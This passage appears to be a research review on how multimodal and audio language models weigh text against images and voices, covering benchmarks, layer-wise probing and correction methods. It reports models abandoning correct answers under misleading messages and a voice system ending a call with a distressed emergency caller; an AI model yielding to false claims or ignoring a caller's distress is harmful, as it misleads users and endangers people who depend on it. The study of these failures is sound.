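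Zhang and colleagues also recorded the probability that InternVL3-8B gave each option. Before any persuasion, the model gave the correct option a probability above 99 percent on 84.9 percent of the questions. After four rounds, it did so on only 38.8 percent. As in Hu's experiment, the probabilities can show conflict that can't be seen from the answers alone.

Reminding the four commercial models to examine the image carefully raised their average accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points. Zhang and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in all the models, so their results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

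### When the image wins

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found tasks in which models mostly follow the image. They altered the text in five kinds of problem so that it contradicted the picture, and subtracted the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image. A positive score therefore means that the image won more often. These are the results for GPT-4o, with its accuracy when it had only one of the two sources:

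| Task | Accuracy, text alone | Accuracy, image alone | Image minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two points in a network connected? | 92.9% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
| Is a function convex or concave? | 94.1% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| What are the roots of a polynomial? | 34.7% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
| Physics and chemistry questions | 92.9% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Is a statement about spatial position true? | 98.8% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

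The five models in the preprint scored from −74.4 to +56.8. In the published version, Pezeshkpour and colleagues report a lowest score of −85.1.

Models tended to follow the text on easy problems and the image on hard ones. For polynomials, this seems to be because a model could read the roots off the plot, where they were marked in red, but had to solve the equation to get them from the text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini read the plots almost perfectly and favoured the image, while the other three models read them poorly and favoured the text.

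How well a model can use each source doesn't fully explain which one it follows. GPT-4o could solve the network and function problems about equally well from either source, but it followed the image for networks and the text for functions. The amount of work may matter even when accuracy is the same. Tracing a path through a table of connections takes many steps, while you can often tell from the signs in a formula whether a curve bends up or down.

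Some of the large negative scores are poor evidence that text overrode perception. Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted only the problems that a model solved when the picture and text agreed, but it could have solved those from the text alone. On the spatial statements, Qwen2-VL-72B was right 97.5 percent of the time when given only the text and 30.6 percent when given only the image. Its score of −74.4 may largely reflect an inability to judge the picture.

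*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) describes a test in both directions, like Stroop's two experiments. Four models received a picture with a mismatched caption and had to report what one of them said or showed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption, so for them the picture interfered more with the words. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision gave up 41 percent of its correct answers after one misleading message. A fixed preference for words or pictures can't account for both results. (The image can also win in robots: Xie and Alanwar tested a control system that sometimes ignored its written instructions and acted on the scene.)

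### Reading a provisional answer from each layer

When a model follows false text, it may have failed to register the picture, or it may have registered it and then answered from the text. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, tried to find out which by looking at the model's layers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and a final step converts the last layer's state into a probability for every possible next token. Li and colleagues applied that final step to the earlier layers as well:

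P_l = softmax(W · h_l)

Here h_l is the state at layer *l*, at the position where the answer will appear. W is the matrix that turns a state into one raw score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues then compared the answer that fits the picture with the answer that fits the text:

log ratio at layer l = log [P_l(visual answer) / P_l(textual answer)]

A positive log ratio means the model favours the picture. If "yellow" has a probability of 0.60 and "brown" has 0.15, the log ratio is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probabilities are swapped, it is about −1.4.

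This analysis used a purpose-built set of 5,969 questions about photographs. Each question comes with two short descriptions that are almost identical, but one contains a false claim. In one example, the photograph shows a yellow banana beside brown doughnuts, and the false description says the banana looks brown. When asked for the banana's main colour, LLaVA-1.6 answered "brown".

The log ratio was positive through the early and middle layers and peaked around layer 15. Between layers 19 and 21, "yellow" was the most probable token. After layer 21, "brown" was the most probable, and "yellow" fell to about tenth.

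To measure how often this happened, Li and colleagues found the layer where each question's probabilities changed most abruptly and compared the average log ratio before and after it. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the ratio moved towards the text in 85 percent of the trials where the model gave the false answer, and towards the picture in 89 percent of those where it answered correctly despite the false text.

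These percentages depend partly on how Li and colleagues sorted the trials. They counted a trial as a failure if it ended with the textual answer, which means its log ratio finished below zero. If the ratio was positive earlier, favouring the visual answer, it could only have moved towards the text. The more informative finding is that, on average, the failures favoured the visual answer until the late layers.

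In LLaVA-1.6, the answer based on the picture appeared in earlier layers than the answer based on the text, but the model still gave the text-based answer. The order is reversed in the race account of Stroop interference, where the word wins because it reaches the response stage first. Layers are not the same as the time course of a person's response, but they are the closest thing to a sequence within a single answer.

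### Restoring the earlier answer

Li and colleagues used this pattern to correct answers without retraining the model. In normal use, nobody has told the system which answer fits the picture, so their rule depends on whether a confident provisional answer survives. It takes the most probable token at the layer of abrupt change and calculates:

confidence = the token's probability at that layer

retention = the token's final probability / its probability at that layer (at most 1)

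strength = confidence × (1 − retention)

The strength determines how far to mix the earlier layer's raw scores into the final ones:

corrected scores = (1 − strength) × final scores + strength × earlier scores

Suppose the probability of "yellow" falls from 0.80 at the earlier layer to 0.20 at the end, while the probability of "brown" rises from 0.10 to 0.70.

1. Retention is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
2. Strength is 0.80 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.
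3. The difference between two raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "Yellow" leads by log(0.80 / 0.10) = 2.08 at the earlier layer and trails by 1.25 at the end.
4. The corrected difference is 0.40 × (−1.25) + 0.60 × 2.08 = 0.75 in favour of "yellow", which is now about twice as probable as "brown".

If "yellow" had kept a probability of 0.72, the strength would be only 0.08 and the output would hardly change. A weak early preference also has little effect. If "yellow" started ahead, 0.40 to 0.30, and ended behind, 0.10 to 0.80, the strength would be 0.30 and the answer would still be "brown".

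Li and colleagues tested the rule on their own questions and on a benchmark of yes/no questions with misleading descriptions. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models always chose the most probable token:

| Model | Own questions, before | Own questions, after | Yes/no questions, before | Yes/no questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 39.6 | 44.1 | 41.1 | 49.6 |
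| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.4 | 49.5 | 28.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6 | 70.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6 | 77.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |

InstructBLIP gained the most, improving by 9.4 points on the yes/no questions when it sampled its answers with some randomness. The correction added only about 8 percent to the time LLaVA-1.5 took per token. But three of the five models still answered fewer than half of the yes/no questions correctly.

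Both parts of the strength formula, confidence and retention, improve the score. On Li and colleagues' own questions, LLaVA-1.6 scored 49.5 percent with both, 47.3 percent without confidence and 45.1 percent without retention.

### Whether the model "knew" the answer

Li and colleagues describe their method as recovering what the model already knew. Their results partly support this description. Mixing in the earlier layer makes answers more accurate, so that layer must contain useful information. For LLaVA-1.6, false text lowered accuracy by 12.5 points compared with accurate text, and the method restored 7.2 of those points.

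The provisional answers are harder to interpret. A positive log ratio means only that the visual answer is more probable than the textual one. Both can still be very improbable, as with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001. The final step was also trained on the output of the last layer, not the middle ones, so its output from a middle layer may not accurately reflect what that layer represents.

Another difficulty is that bananas are usually yellow, so "yellow" could have come from the word "banana" in the question instead of the picture. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Golovanevsky and colleagues on pictures with unusual colours, in which the expected colour dominated the early layers and the colour in the picture dominated later ones. It is therefore risky to assume that an early answer came from the picture just because it matches. A purple banana described as brown would be a better test, because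 the word "banana" couldn't explain "purple" leading in the middle layers.

Li and colleagues tried to exclude questions the model could not answer by keeping only those it answered correctly five times out of five when given the accurate description. But the accurate description contains the answer, so a model could pass this screen without using the picture. Zhang and colleagues' screen gave the models no helpful text, so it is better evidence of what a model can see.

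The correction rule doesn't refer to the picture either. It restores any confident answer that the later layers change, even when the change corrected a mistake. The rule also improved results on a test of whether models can tell if an object is present, which contains no misleading text. InstructBLIP's score on that test, which combines false alarms and misses, rose from 80.0 to 85.4. Late layers may therefore disrupt good answers for reasons other than a conflict with the prompt.

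It is safer to say that the model often had usable information favouring the right answer than that it knew the answer. A middle layer's answer could also be provisional, produced before the model has fully taken the text into account. In that case, the later change of answer is a mistake only if the model should have given the text less weight.

### How much weight the text deserves

Following text can be a good policy if the text is usually accurate. In Deng and colleagues' test with photographs, accurate text raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by about 7 points compared with no text, and false text lowered it by about 35. Adding text would therefore help this model overall if more than about 83 percent of it were accurate. Many ordinary captions may be that reliable, but the same policy looks irrational on a benchmark where most of the text is false.

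The ideal-observer rule gives a more exact answer for quantities such as position or length. It weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which measures how widely the source's errors spread:

weight of image = (1 / σ²_image) / (1 / σ²_image + 1 / σ²_text)

best estimate = weight of image × image value + weight of text × text value

The two weights add up to 1. Suppose a picture puts a marker at 0.60 on a line from 0 to 1, with a typical error (σ) of 0.05, and a sentence puts it at 0.50, with a typical error of 0.10. The inverse variances are 400 and 100, so the picture gets a weight of 0.8 and the best estimate is 0.58. If blur raises the picture's typical error to 0.20, its inverse variance falls to 25, its weight falls to 0.2, and the best estimate becomes 0.52.

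People follow this rule closely when they combine vision and touch, and rely more on touch when an experimenter makes the visual information noisier. The rule assumes that the two sources have independent errors and describe the same thing. When two signals probably have different causes, people combine them less.

Colours and objects can't be averaged like positions, but their odds can be combined on the same principle. If the picture favours "yellow" by 20 to 1 and the text independently favours "brown" by 4 to 1, "yellow" is ahead by 5 to 1. If a dark photograph favoured "yellow" by only 2 to 1, the same text would make "brown" the better answer.

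### How six models weight a picture and a sentence

Xie and Alanwar used the ideal-observer rule to test six open models on estimating the position of a marker on a ruled line. The picture showed the marker as a blob at six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the marker's position either exactly or as an interval, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", with six levels of precision. The prompt stated that the picture and the sentence referred to the same marker.

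Xie and Alanwar first measured each model's errors with only the picture and with only the sentence, and used those errors to calculate the ideal weight for each source. They then made the two sources disagree by 0.05 or 0.10 and estimated the actual weights from the models' answers. If the picture shows 0.60 and the sentence gives 0.50, for example, an answer of 0.53 implies a weight of 0.3 for the picture.

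All six models gave the picture more weight in conditions where the ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little. The slope measures how much a model's weight changes for each unit of change in the ideal weight, so a slope of 1 would be a perfect adjustment. If the ideal weight rises by 0.40, a model with a slope of 0.25 raises its own by only 0.10.

| Model | Slope, interval treated as equally likely positions | Slope, interval treated as a bell curve |
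|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The first column is the better comparison, because "between 0.4 and 0.6" doesn't imply that values near the middle are more likely. The difference between the columns shows how much the result depends on how the ideal observer interprets the sentence. Two of the models look almost perfect under the bell-curve assumption.

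Even a slope near 1 wouldn't show that a model combines the sources as an ideal observer does. Between 39 and 78 percent of the answers, depending on the model, exactly copied the midpoint of the stated interval. A model with an average weight of 0.3 for the picture may answer 0.50, the midpoint, on 70 percent of trials and 0.60, the position in the picture, on the rest, while an ideal observer with that weight would answer 0.53 every time. Copying makes sense when the sentence gives an exact position, but it did so at only one of the six levels of precision.

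The models could also rely too much on the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B gave a clear picture a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated the exact position, which left nothing for the picture to add. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made positions much harder to read, five of the models nearly ignored the picture. They gave it average weights between 0.00 and 0.07, while the ideal weights were between 0.02 and 0.20.

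### Purple bananas and green stop signs

A prompt can also suggest an answer without making a false claim. The word "banana", for example, suggests yellow. Xie and Alanwar tested how strong such expectations are by recolouring objects in photographs, so that a banana was purple or a stop sign green. They put a box around the object and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?"

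The six models reported the colour in the picture on 64 to 79 percent of the clear photographs. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. For objects with no typical colour, such as cars and cups, naming the object left the probability unchanged or raised it by up to 0.09, so the drop for the other objects seems to come from their expected colour.

This comparison measures only what the noun adds, so it probably underestimates the effect of the expectation, because a model can recognise a purple banana without being told what it is. Still, the noun's small effect suggests that associations between words are not enough to explain the much larger effect of false descriptions in other tests. A false description of the banana as brown gives the model a specific answer that it can copy.

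Xie and Alanwar also reduced the colour in the photographs in steps. In five of the six models, the noun's influence grew as the colour faded. Naming the object in the question, instead of saying "object", lowered the probability of the picture's colour by 6 to 12 percent at first and by 10 to 36 percent at the fourth step. An ideal observer would also rely more on expectation when the picture is less clear. It is unknown whether the models did so by the right amount, because the benchmark Xie and Alanwar built to test this made poor predictions even for objects with no typical colour.

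## How audio models follow spoken words over voices and sounds

Spoken words can interfere with how people judge a voice. In the auditory version of the Stroop task, people hear the words "high" and "low" spoken at a high or low pitch and report the pitch. They take longer when the word contradicts the pitch. In 1981, Green and Barber found a similar effect when people judged whether a speaker was a man or a woman. People were slower when the word suggested the opposite sex, such as "girl" in a man's voice.

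Emotional speech gives a less one-sided result. Kitayama and Ishii (2002) played listeners pleasant and unpleasant words spoken in pleasant and unpleasant tones, and asked them to judge either the meaning or the tone while ignoring the other. Americans had more trouble ignoring the meaning, while Japanese listeners had more trouble ignoring the tone. In a 2003 follow-up, bilingual Filipinos also had more trouble ignoring the tone, in both Tagalog and English, so the difference seems to depend more on culture than on language.

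People don't always favour the words over the voice, and which they favour probably depends a good deal on what they have learned to pay attention to. Audio language models mostly favour the words, though not for every feature of a recording.

### False claims about background sounds

SAC-Bench, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, adds spoken claims to recordings of 188 kinds of sound. In one task, the model picks the sound in the recording from five options. In another, two sounds follow each other and the model chooses between the two possible orders. These are the percentages of correct answers for five open models:

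| Model | Which sound: no speech | Speech agrees | Speech conflicts | Which order: no speech | Speech agrees | Speech conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 46.7 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 43.6 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 81.4 | 76.2 | 35.6 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.6 | 83.0 | 39.8 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 58.4 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 88.0 | 79.4 | 32.9 | 72.6 | 96.8 | 7.5 |
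| Spatial-Omni | 78.2 | 76.1 | 51.3 | 92.7 | 86.2 | 70.5 |

The models identified sounds 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points less accurately when the speech conflicted with the sound than when it agreed. Four of the five did well without speech, so an inability to recognise the sounds can't explain the gap. Only MOSS-Audio did better with agreeing speech than with none. This may be because speech covers part of the sound, and because some agreeing claims only say that a different sound is absent, which doesn't identify the correct one.

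The results for order are more striking because the speech starts 0.2 seconds after the second sound ends, so it can't drown out either sound. Step-Audio-2-mini chose the falsely claimed order on 92.4 percent of conflict trials. It also did much better with a true claim than with no speech, so it seems to have repeated the claim whether it was true or false. However, the claim came last in the recording, and putting the speech first would show whether that matters.

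Making the speech quieter weakened its influence without removing it. When the speech was 10 decibels quieter than the sound, the models picked the sound that the speech falsely claimed 39.2 to 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the speech was 10 decibels louder than the sound, the rate was 11.9 to 25.0 percentage points higher. The salience account would predict this increase, but louder speech also makes the sound harder to hear.

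Claims that named the wrong sound misled the models 13.7 to 29.1 percentage points more often than claims that only hinted at it. When a claim names the sound, a model can match that word with one of the answer options, much as CLIP favours captions that repeat a printed word. But matching can't explain all the errors, because Audio Flamingo Next still followed the hints 50.7 percent of the time.

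False claims caused no comparable drop in SAC-Bench when the models had to judge the timing of a sound relative to the speech itself. Audio Flamingo Next even improved, from 73.9 percent with agreeing claims to 84.1 percent with conflicting ones. Wang and colleagues don't explain why this task differs, but the result shows that a false claim doesn't override every judgement about a recording.

Another part of the study is closer to a flanker task. Spatial-Omni, which receives sound from several directions, had to choose which of four paths a moving sound took. A voice claimed a path and could also move. Compared with trials where everything agreed, accuracy was 9.9 points lower when only the spoken claim gave the reverse path, and 20.1 points lower when only the voice's movement did. When the conflicting path was at right angles to the sound's path, accuracy fell by 15.8 points for the claim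 and 13.0 for the movement. The voice's movement is unrelated to its words, so some of the interference in this model is ordinary distraction by a competing source.

### Words that contradict the speaker's voice

In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) had synthetic speakers describe their own voices falsely. A speaker with an elderly voice might claim to be a child, or several speakers might claim that only one person is talking. Their benchmark, VoxParadox, has 2,000 such recordings in ten tasks. Twelve models scored between 6.1 and 30.9 percent, and on average they chose the answer the words implied 64.3 percent of the time. GPT-4o Audio followed the words on 81.6 percent of the questions and gave the correct answer on 8.6 percent.

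Some of these questions have more than one reasonable answer. Pang and colleagues ask "What is the speaker's gender?", but in ordinary life people's statements about their own gender are usually better evidence than the pitch of their voice. The questions about intonation don't have this problem, because someone who claims to be speaking with a rising tone may be wrong. Yet only two of the 12 models scored higher on intonation than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

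Playing the recordings backwards is a better test because it makes the words unintelligible but preserves features such as pitch and loudness. Pang and colleagues tested seven models this way, and also reversed the answers where the order of events mattered. Six of the seven then scored between 33.6 and 43.9 percent, and the share of their answers that matched the words fell to between 21.0 and 30.1 percent, close to guessing. These models could therefore report at least some features of the voice, and intelligible words had made their answers worse. Reversing the letters of a printed colour word had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

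A model can follow the voice for one feature and the words for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted the speakers correctly 92.5 percent of the time but identified the emotion correctly only 6 percent. Audio Flamingo 2 had the highest average score largely because it answered 99 percent of the gender questions correctly. It averaged 23.3 percent on the other nine tasks.

*DEAF* also tested people, although on a smaller sample of its recordings. Four listeners judged 100 conflict recordings of each kind. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of seven models:

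| Feature to report | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in the voice | 51.7 | 0.4–14.6 |
| Background sounds | 75.0 | 0.7–14.3 |
| Speaker's age or gender | 100.0 | 0.9–72.8 |

The comparison favours people somewhat, because they chose from a list while the models answered freely. People still got nearly half the emotions wrong. The words may have misled them, or the synthetic voices may not have expressed the emotions clearly. The study doesn't show which, because its listeners heard no recordings in which word and voice agreed. The voices were clearly good enough for judging age and gender, so poor recordings can't explain the models' errors there.

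*DEAF* concludes that models detect differences in the voice but don't act on them. This rests partly on a sensitivity score that doesn't measure what its name suggests. The score counts how often the grade given to an answer changes between a matching and a conflicting recording of the same sentence. Suppose a model ignores the voice and answers "happy" whenever the words are happy:

1. With a happy voice, the answer "happy" counts as correct.
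2. With a sad voice, the same answer counts as an error that follows the words.
3. The grade has changed, so the model counts as sensitive to the voice, although its answer was the same.

A model that can't detect tone could therefore get a perfect score. GPT-4o-Audio scored 94.0 percent for sensitivity to emotion but was right only 0.4 percent of the time. The backwards recordings in VoxParadox are much better evidence that models can detect features of the voice that their answers don't reflect.

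### When nobody asks about the voice

Benchmark questions refer directly to the voice, but in a conversation the model has to notice it unprompted. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) found that commercial spoken-conversation systems often behave as if they had received only a transcript. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) describes an example in which GPT Realtime 2 ended a call with an emergency caller who was crying but insisted that everything was fine.

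When asked directly, these systems could mostly detect whether a speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. They were worse at recognising age and accent. Most mistook an older adult reading a child's script for a child.

This failure differs from Stroop interference, which affects people even though they know the task. The voice systems could often perform the task but didn't take the voice into account until someone asked about it. Telling them to pay attention to the delivery helped only partly and inconsistently, so the lack of a question isn't the only cause.

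### Written text beside a recording

Billa studied the simplest conflict between a recording and text in the prompt, where a written transcript disagrees with the recording about what someone said. For example, the recording may mention three cats while the transcript mentions five. The conflict is between spoken and written words and doesn't involve tone of voice. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be wrong and an instruction to answer from the recording.

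| Model | Errors with the recording alone | Answers that follow the text, all languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% |
| Ultravox | 17.8% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.1% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% |

Billa then replaced the recording with an automatic transcript, so that the model had two conflicting texts. The share of answers that followed the misleading text fell to 1.6 percent for Gemini and 0.9 percent for GPT-4o. This comparison was slightly easier because it left out the recordings whose crucial word the software had transcribed wrongly, but these were only about 7 percent of the total, too few to explain the result. Both models could follow the instruction about which source to trust when both sources were text, but they often failed when one was sound.

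The translation account of Stroop interference predicts this, because the written words are already in the form the model answers in and the spoken words are not. But another of Billa's results seems to count against it. Under this account, telling Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering should have removed the disadvantage of sound, but it raised the rate of following the text from 19.0 to 33.0 percent in English and Japanese. The result is hard to interpret because the new prompt left out the instruction to answer from what the model hears, and the required answer format had no field for a transcription, so the model may never have written one.

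Three of the models followed the text more often in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic than in European languages. Billa's test didn't involve tone of voice, so this result is consistent with Kitayama and Ishii's finding that Japanese listeners had trouble ignoring it.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested how well models recognize emotion in speech. In one part of their LISTEN benchmark, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in emotional voices. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the emotion 34.0 percent of the time from the recording alone, but only 19.8 percent of the time when it also received a transcript. The transcript repeated words already in the recording, so their written form must have made the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 34.9 to 41.7 percent with the transcript.

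Chen and colleagues interpret frequent "neutral" answers as a sign that the models rely on the words. But the models also tended to answer "neutral" when the audio contained only laughter, sighs and other wordless sounds, so some of these answers may be a default when a model can't identify the emotion.

LISTEN's conflict recordings are sarcastic remarks from television shows, and the results on them are weak evidence that models follow the words over the voice. The models often answered "ridicule", which suggests that they noticed the sarcasm, but the benchmark counted this as wrong when the label was another emotion, such as anger. Adding a transcript didn't reduce any model's accuracy.

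Banerjee and colleagues tested the conflict more directly in October 2026. Their prompts paired a written claim about the speaker, such as "The speaker's emotion is angry", with a recording of a happy voice, and included a warning that the two might not match. The average text-dominance rate was 0.78. It was above 0.9 for most models on the speaker's gender, but ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 on sarcasm. When given only the recording, no model judged sarcasm correctly on more than 21.1 percent of trials, so the lower rates on sarcasm don't mean that the models followed the voice instead.

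*DEAF* combined both kinds of conflict. When the prompt stated the correct emotion, GPT-4o-Audio was right 93.6 percent of the time. When the prompt stated a false one, the model followed it 94.8 percent of the time, or 99.7 percent when the spoken words supported the same false answer. One of its answers about a happy voice began "Based on the context described" and then described the voice as intense, sharp and conveying anger. The model had apparently inferred the sound of the voice from the text.

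### What the encoder keeps of the voice

A model can use the voice only if its encoder preserves information about it. Pain is a good test of this because it changes the voice without changing the words. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of 51 people, many made while the speaker held a hand in ice-cold water. The speakers read neutral sentences and also rated their pain aloud on a scale from 1 to 10.

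Seven models classified each recording as pain or no pain. They were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the pain recordings and its accuracy on the no-pain recordings, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. The models scored between 48.1 and 50.2 percent on the neutral sentences and between 89.1 and 99.7 percent on the spoken ratings. Twenty labelled examples from the same speaker hardly improved the scores on the neutral sentences.

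Li and colleagues then trained probes on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-Omni. A probe on the first block of the encoder identified pain from the neutral sentences with 74.1 percent accuracy in speakers absent from its training data. Accuracy declined steadily through the rest of the encoder and the language model. For the spoken ratings, accuracy rose to almost 100 percent inside the encoder and stayed there. Kimi-Audio showed the same pattern. Both encoders started from a Whisper speech recogniser, and the words are easier to decode from their later layers, while information about the voice is harder to recover.

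This loss is not interference, because the neutral sentences don't contradict the voice. It would weaken the vocal signal before any conflict with the words began, much as faint ink would make the color harder to see in a Stroop task. Some of the gap between 74 and 50 percent may also come from a difference in training, since the probe learned what pain sounds like from 41 speakers, while the models had to rely on their earlier training.

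To test whether the models could detect the relevant features, Li and colleagues made pairs of recordings that differed greatly in one feature, such as pitch. Human listeners chose the right recording 98.7 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on every pitch comparison but still couldn't identify pain, so it detected pitch without connecting it to pain. Qwen2.5-Omni was right on only 60 percent, which is not reliably better than guessing. Yet a simple statistical model could recover about half of the variation in pitch from its last layers, so Qwen2.5-Omni retained pitch information that it couldn't report.

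The same features became useful when Li and colleagues wrote them into the prompt as numbers with explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two recordings of one speaker expressed more pain. It scored 49.5 percent with the recordings and their transcripts, 81.7 percent with the numbers added, and 89.4 percent with the numbers alone. The explanations may have supplied knowledge about pain that the model lacked, but it is still surprising that the recordings made its answers worse.

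Pang and colleagues also found both problems, using their own probes. Information about the voice can weaken in the deeper layers of the encoder and where the encoder connects to the language model, and the language model often doesn't use what is left.

### Following a false claim through one model

Banerjee and colleagues traced the second problem only in Qwen2-Audio, the most text-dominant of the models that passed their screening. A linear probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from layer 13 of the encoder onwards, and the projector preserved this information as it passed the signal to the language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, information about pain largely fades. The two results are compatible, because gender is easier to hear than pain, and pitch, one of the main cues to gender, survives comparatively well. But they report no such probe for emotion, so their results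 don't show that emotion survives equally well.

They then estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer, using a method called attribution patching. It compares a component's activation on two versions of the input, such as one with a false claim and one without, and approximates the effect of swapping them:

estimated effect ≈ (activation on version 2 − activation on version 1) × gradient

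The gradient is how much the output score changes per unit of a small change in the activation. Multiplying it by the difference in activation gives the estimated effect, so a difference of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 give an effect of 0.2. The effects added up to 3.29 for text and 0.18 for audio, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The top 20 percent of components were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. The ratio measures how strongly each source influences the answer, which usually follows the text, but it doesn't explain why the text has more influence.

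Strengthening the audio could correct the imbalance. In *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), Cho and colleagues proposed back-patching, which copies the audio's activations from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the model from there, so the audio passes through the layers in between a second time. They reported a gain of 16 percentage points when speech and text disagreed about what someone had said.

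In Qwen2-Audio, the false claim's answer was initially about 1,500 times as probable as the answer the voice supported. The best back-patch in the main experiment reduced that ratio to about 900, which made no difference in practice. Multiplying the audio's activations by five didn't help either, and accuracy when there was no conflict fell from 100 to 10 percent.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested back-patching on the kind of conflict Cho and colleagues designed it for. On 300 items, it corrected 14 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 20.7 to 21.3 percent. Their synthetic speech differed from that used by Cho and colleagues, and the method may depend on finely tuned settings. Because back-patching failed even on its original task, its failure with voices is not evidence for or against the two kinds of conflict having the same cause.

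Weakening the text worked better. Banerjee and colleagues prevented selected positions in the sequence from attending to the false claim. These are the results for emotion:

| Answer format | Positions that can't attend to the claim | Text-dominance rate | Accuracy without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | None | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Multiple choice | The answer position | 0.98 | 1.00 |
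| Multiple choice | Every position after the claim | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Free answer | None | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Free answer | Every generated word, middle layers only | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Free answer | Every generated word, all layers | 0.18 | 0.67 |

In multiple choice, the question and options come after the claim, so their positions can pick up its content. The answer position can then get that content from them even when it can't attend to the claim itself. A free answer has no options to carry the claim, and the model seems to attend to the claim directly as it writes each word. Blocking this attention in the middle layers cut the text-dominance rate from 1.00 to 0.38 for emotion and from 1.00 to 0.43 for gender, while blocking it in the late layers had no effect. In LLaVA-1.6, by contrast, the model often favored the answer that fitted the picture until the late layers, though the two studies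 measured different things.

In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, blocking every position after the claim greatly reduced text dominance in multiple choice as well, but it also damaged the model's ability to do the task. The damage was smaller for gender, where the rate of text dominance fell from 0.93 to 0.28 and accuracy without conflict fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Given these figures, their conclusion that the repair works only for free answers and that multiple-choice benchmarks may miss such effects is too strong.

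When there was no recording and the claim was the only evidence, the model was equally accurate with and without the block, so it did not simply lose access to the claim in the successful free-answer condition. But the experiment was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of 0.38 runs from 0.21 to 0.57. Nobody has repeated the tracing in a second model, and Qwen2-Audio's encoder belongs to the Whisper family, so a model with a different encoder might behave differently.

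With the claim blocked, Qwen2-Audio named the correct emotion in 50 percent of its free answers, up from none. It had scored 54.1 percent on emotion in the multiple-choice test with no claim, so the block seems to have removed most of the claim's effect. It named the correct gender in 57 percent of its free answers, far below the 98.7 percent it had scored from the voice alone. Either the claim still affected its answers about gender by some other route, or the block itself made the voice harder to use.

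## What in training makes models favour words

Disabling attention heads or blocking a false claim can show how words reach a model's answer, but not why training gave them so much influence. Researchers have proposed several causes, which are hard to tell apart because a typical model's training includes most of them at once.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Contrastive training rewards an image encoder for picking a picture's own caption out of a batch of thousands. If a poster has "Summer Sale" printed on it and its caption is "Summer sale poster", the encoder can succeed by matching the letters alone. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call captions that repeat the text in an image "parrot captions" and argue that CLIP learned to read from them.

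A text detector run on nearly 2 billion captioned web pictures from LAION-2B, a public collection, found text in 54.6 percent of them. In 61 percent of the pictures with text, at least one visible word also appeared in the caption. Across the whole collection, 15 percent of caption words were visible in the picture, or 30 percent when near matches were counted to allow for the detector's misspellings.

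LAION's makers had used OpenAI's CLIP to score each picture against its caption, and dropped pairs with a cosine below 0.28. To find out how much the text contributes to this score, Lin and colleagues painted over it:

| Change to pictures with text | Average cosine with the caption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.336 |
| Paint over the words that the caption repeats | 0.299 |
| Paint over areas of similar size and shape at random | 0.334 |

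When CLIP converts its cosines into percentages, a caption that loses the repeated words becomes almost 40 times less probable relative to a competitor whose score stays the same. A filter based on CLIP therefore favours pairs whose captions repeat the text. In Conceptual 12M, which was built with rules instead of CLIP scores, only 17 percent of caption words had a near match in the picture. The two collections differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that parrot captions are common on the web and that filtering with CLIP increases their share.

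Lin and colleagues then trained small encoders from scratch on different selections of three million pairs, and tested how well they recognised objects in ImageNet:

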